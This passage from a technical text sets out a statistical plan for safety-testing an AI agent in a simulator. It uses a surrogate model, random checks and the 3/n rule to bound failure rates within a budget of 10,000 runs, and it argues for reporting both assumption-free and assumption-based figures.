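This is good evidence that unfamiliarity is worth acting on, but a failure rate of 20% is far from ruling failures out. The calibration data contains only familiar steps, so the conformal guarantee limits how often the filter flags a familiar step by mistake. A tester instead needs a limit on how often the filter misses an unfamiliar one. The team also points out that predictions for familiar steps can be wrong.

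A tester can estimate how often the surrogate misses a failure without warning by withholding known failures from its training data, as the cyclone researchers did with the strongest storms. If the surrogate flags each of 60 withheld failures or marks it as unfamiliar, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of similar failures it misses. The 60 have to come from ordinary testing, because the surrogate was likely to recognise any failures it helped to find. The tester still has to judge whether failures nobody has seen are similar enough for the bound to apply.

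### A plan for 10,000 original runs

Suppose the original environment is a simulator that takes 30 seconds per run. Ten thousand runs then take about three and a half days on one machine. The table shows a reasonable way to use these runs, with invented results.

| Original runs | Which tests | Result | What the tester can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | Training data, from ordinary conditions and near the predicted failure boundary | The finished surrogate flags one test in 1,000 | Nothing about safety |
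| 1,000 | The flagged tests with the highest predicted risk | 40 failures | These failures are real |
| 2,000 | A random sample of all flagged tests | 20 failures | Flagged failures occur 0.6 to 1.5 times in 100,000 runs |
| 1,000 | A random sample of the 1% of "safe" tests on which the ensemble disagrees most | No failures | Missed failures in unfamiliar conditions occur less than 3 times in 100,000 runs |
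| 3,000 | A random sample of all "safe" tests | No failures | Missed failures of any kind occur less than once in 1,000 runs |

The tester has to stop training the surrogate before the other 7,000 runs begin, and decide in advance how many runs each row gets. Otherwise the "safe" region could change to fit the results, and the tester could keep running tests until there was a stretch without failures. The estimate of one in 100,000 uses only the 2,000 flagged tests chosen at random. The 40 failures from the top of the ranking are left out of it and go to the engineers who fix the agent.

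Without any assumptions, the tester can add the limit for flagged failures to the limit for all missed ones and claim a total failure rate below about one in 1,000. (Each limit could be wrong, so 95% confidence in the sum requires slightly higher confidence in each part.) Nearly all of that figure comes from the last row. If the tester had spent all 10,000 runs on random tests and seen no failures, the upper limit would have been tighter, at three in 10,000. But if the true rate were one in 100,000, those tests would have had a 90% chance of finding no failures for the engineers to fix. The surrogate therefore makes failures easier to find, but the tester can't claim as low a failure rate.

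The tester can make a much stronger claim by assuming that the surrogate is right wherever its ensemble agrees. Missed failures can then lie only in the unfamiliar 1%, and the total is below 4.5 in 100,000, or about one in 22,000. If the surrogate also catches all 60 withheld failures, the tester can allow for the 5% it might still miss and claim about one in 21,000. Training logs from earlier versions of the agent already contain many failures, so they could supply those 60 without using up the budget. DreamTest's logs are a reason for caution, though, because 30% to 60% of the finished agents' failures had been logged as passes.

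An honest report would give both figures and state the assumption that separates them. Neither figure is close to one in a million. Among the approaches in this section, 10,000 runs can reach that limit only when the failure requires several separate steps, and only under the untested assumption that those steps have no common cause.

During development, most of the runs should go to the search, because the agent will soon change anyway. Before a release, the random checks matter more, but their limit improves slowly. Moving another 1,000 runs into the last row would lower it only from one in 1,000 to one in 1,333. The 1,000 runs in unfamiliar conditions achieve more per run if disagreement ranks errors well, because they cover a region with only 1% of the total probability.

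If one of the 3,000 random checks fails, the upper limit rises to about one in 630. More importantly, the surrogate has confidently missed a failure that may be about thirty times more common than all the flagged ones combined. The engineers should find its cause, fix the agent, and add the case to the surrogate's training data. Because these changes alter both the agent and the surrogate, the old checks no longer count, and establishing a limit of one in 1,000 takes another 3,000 random checks without a failure.
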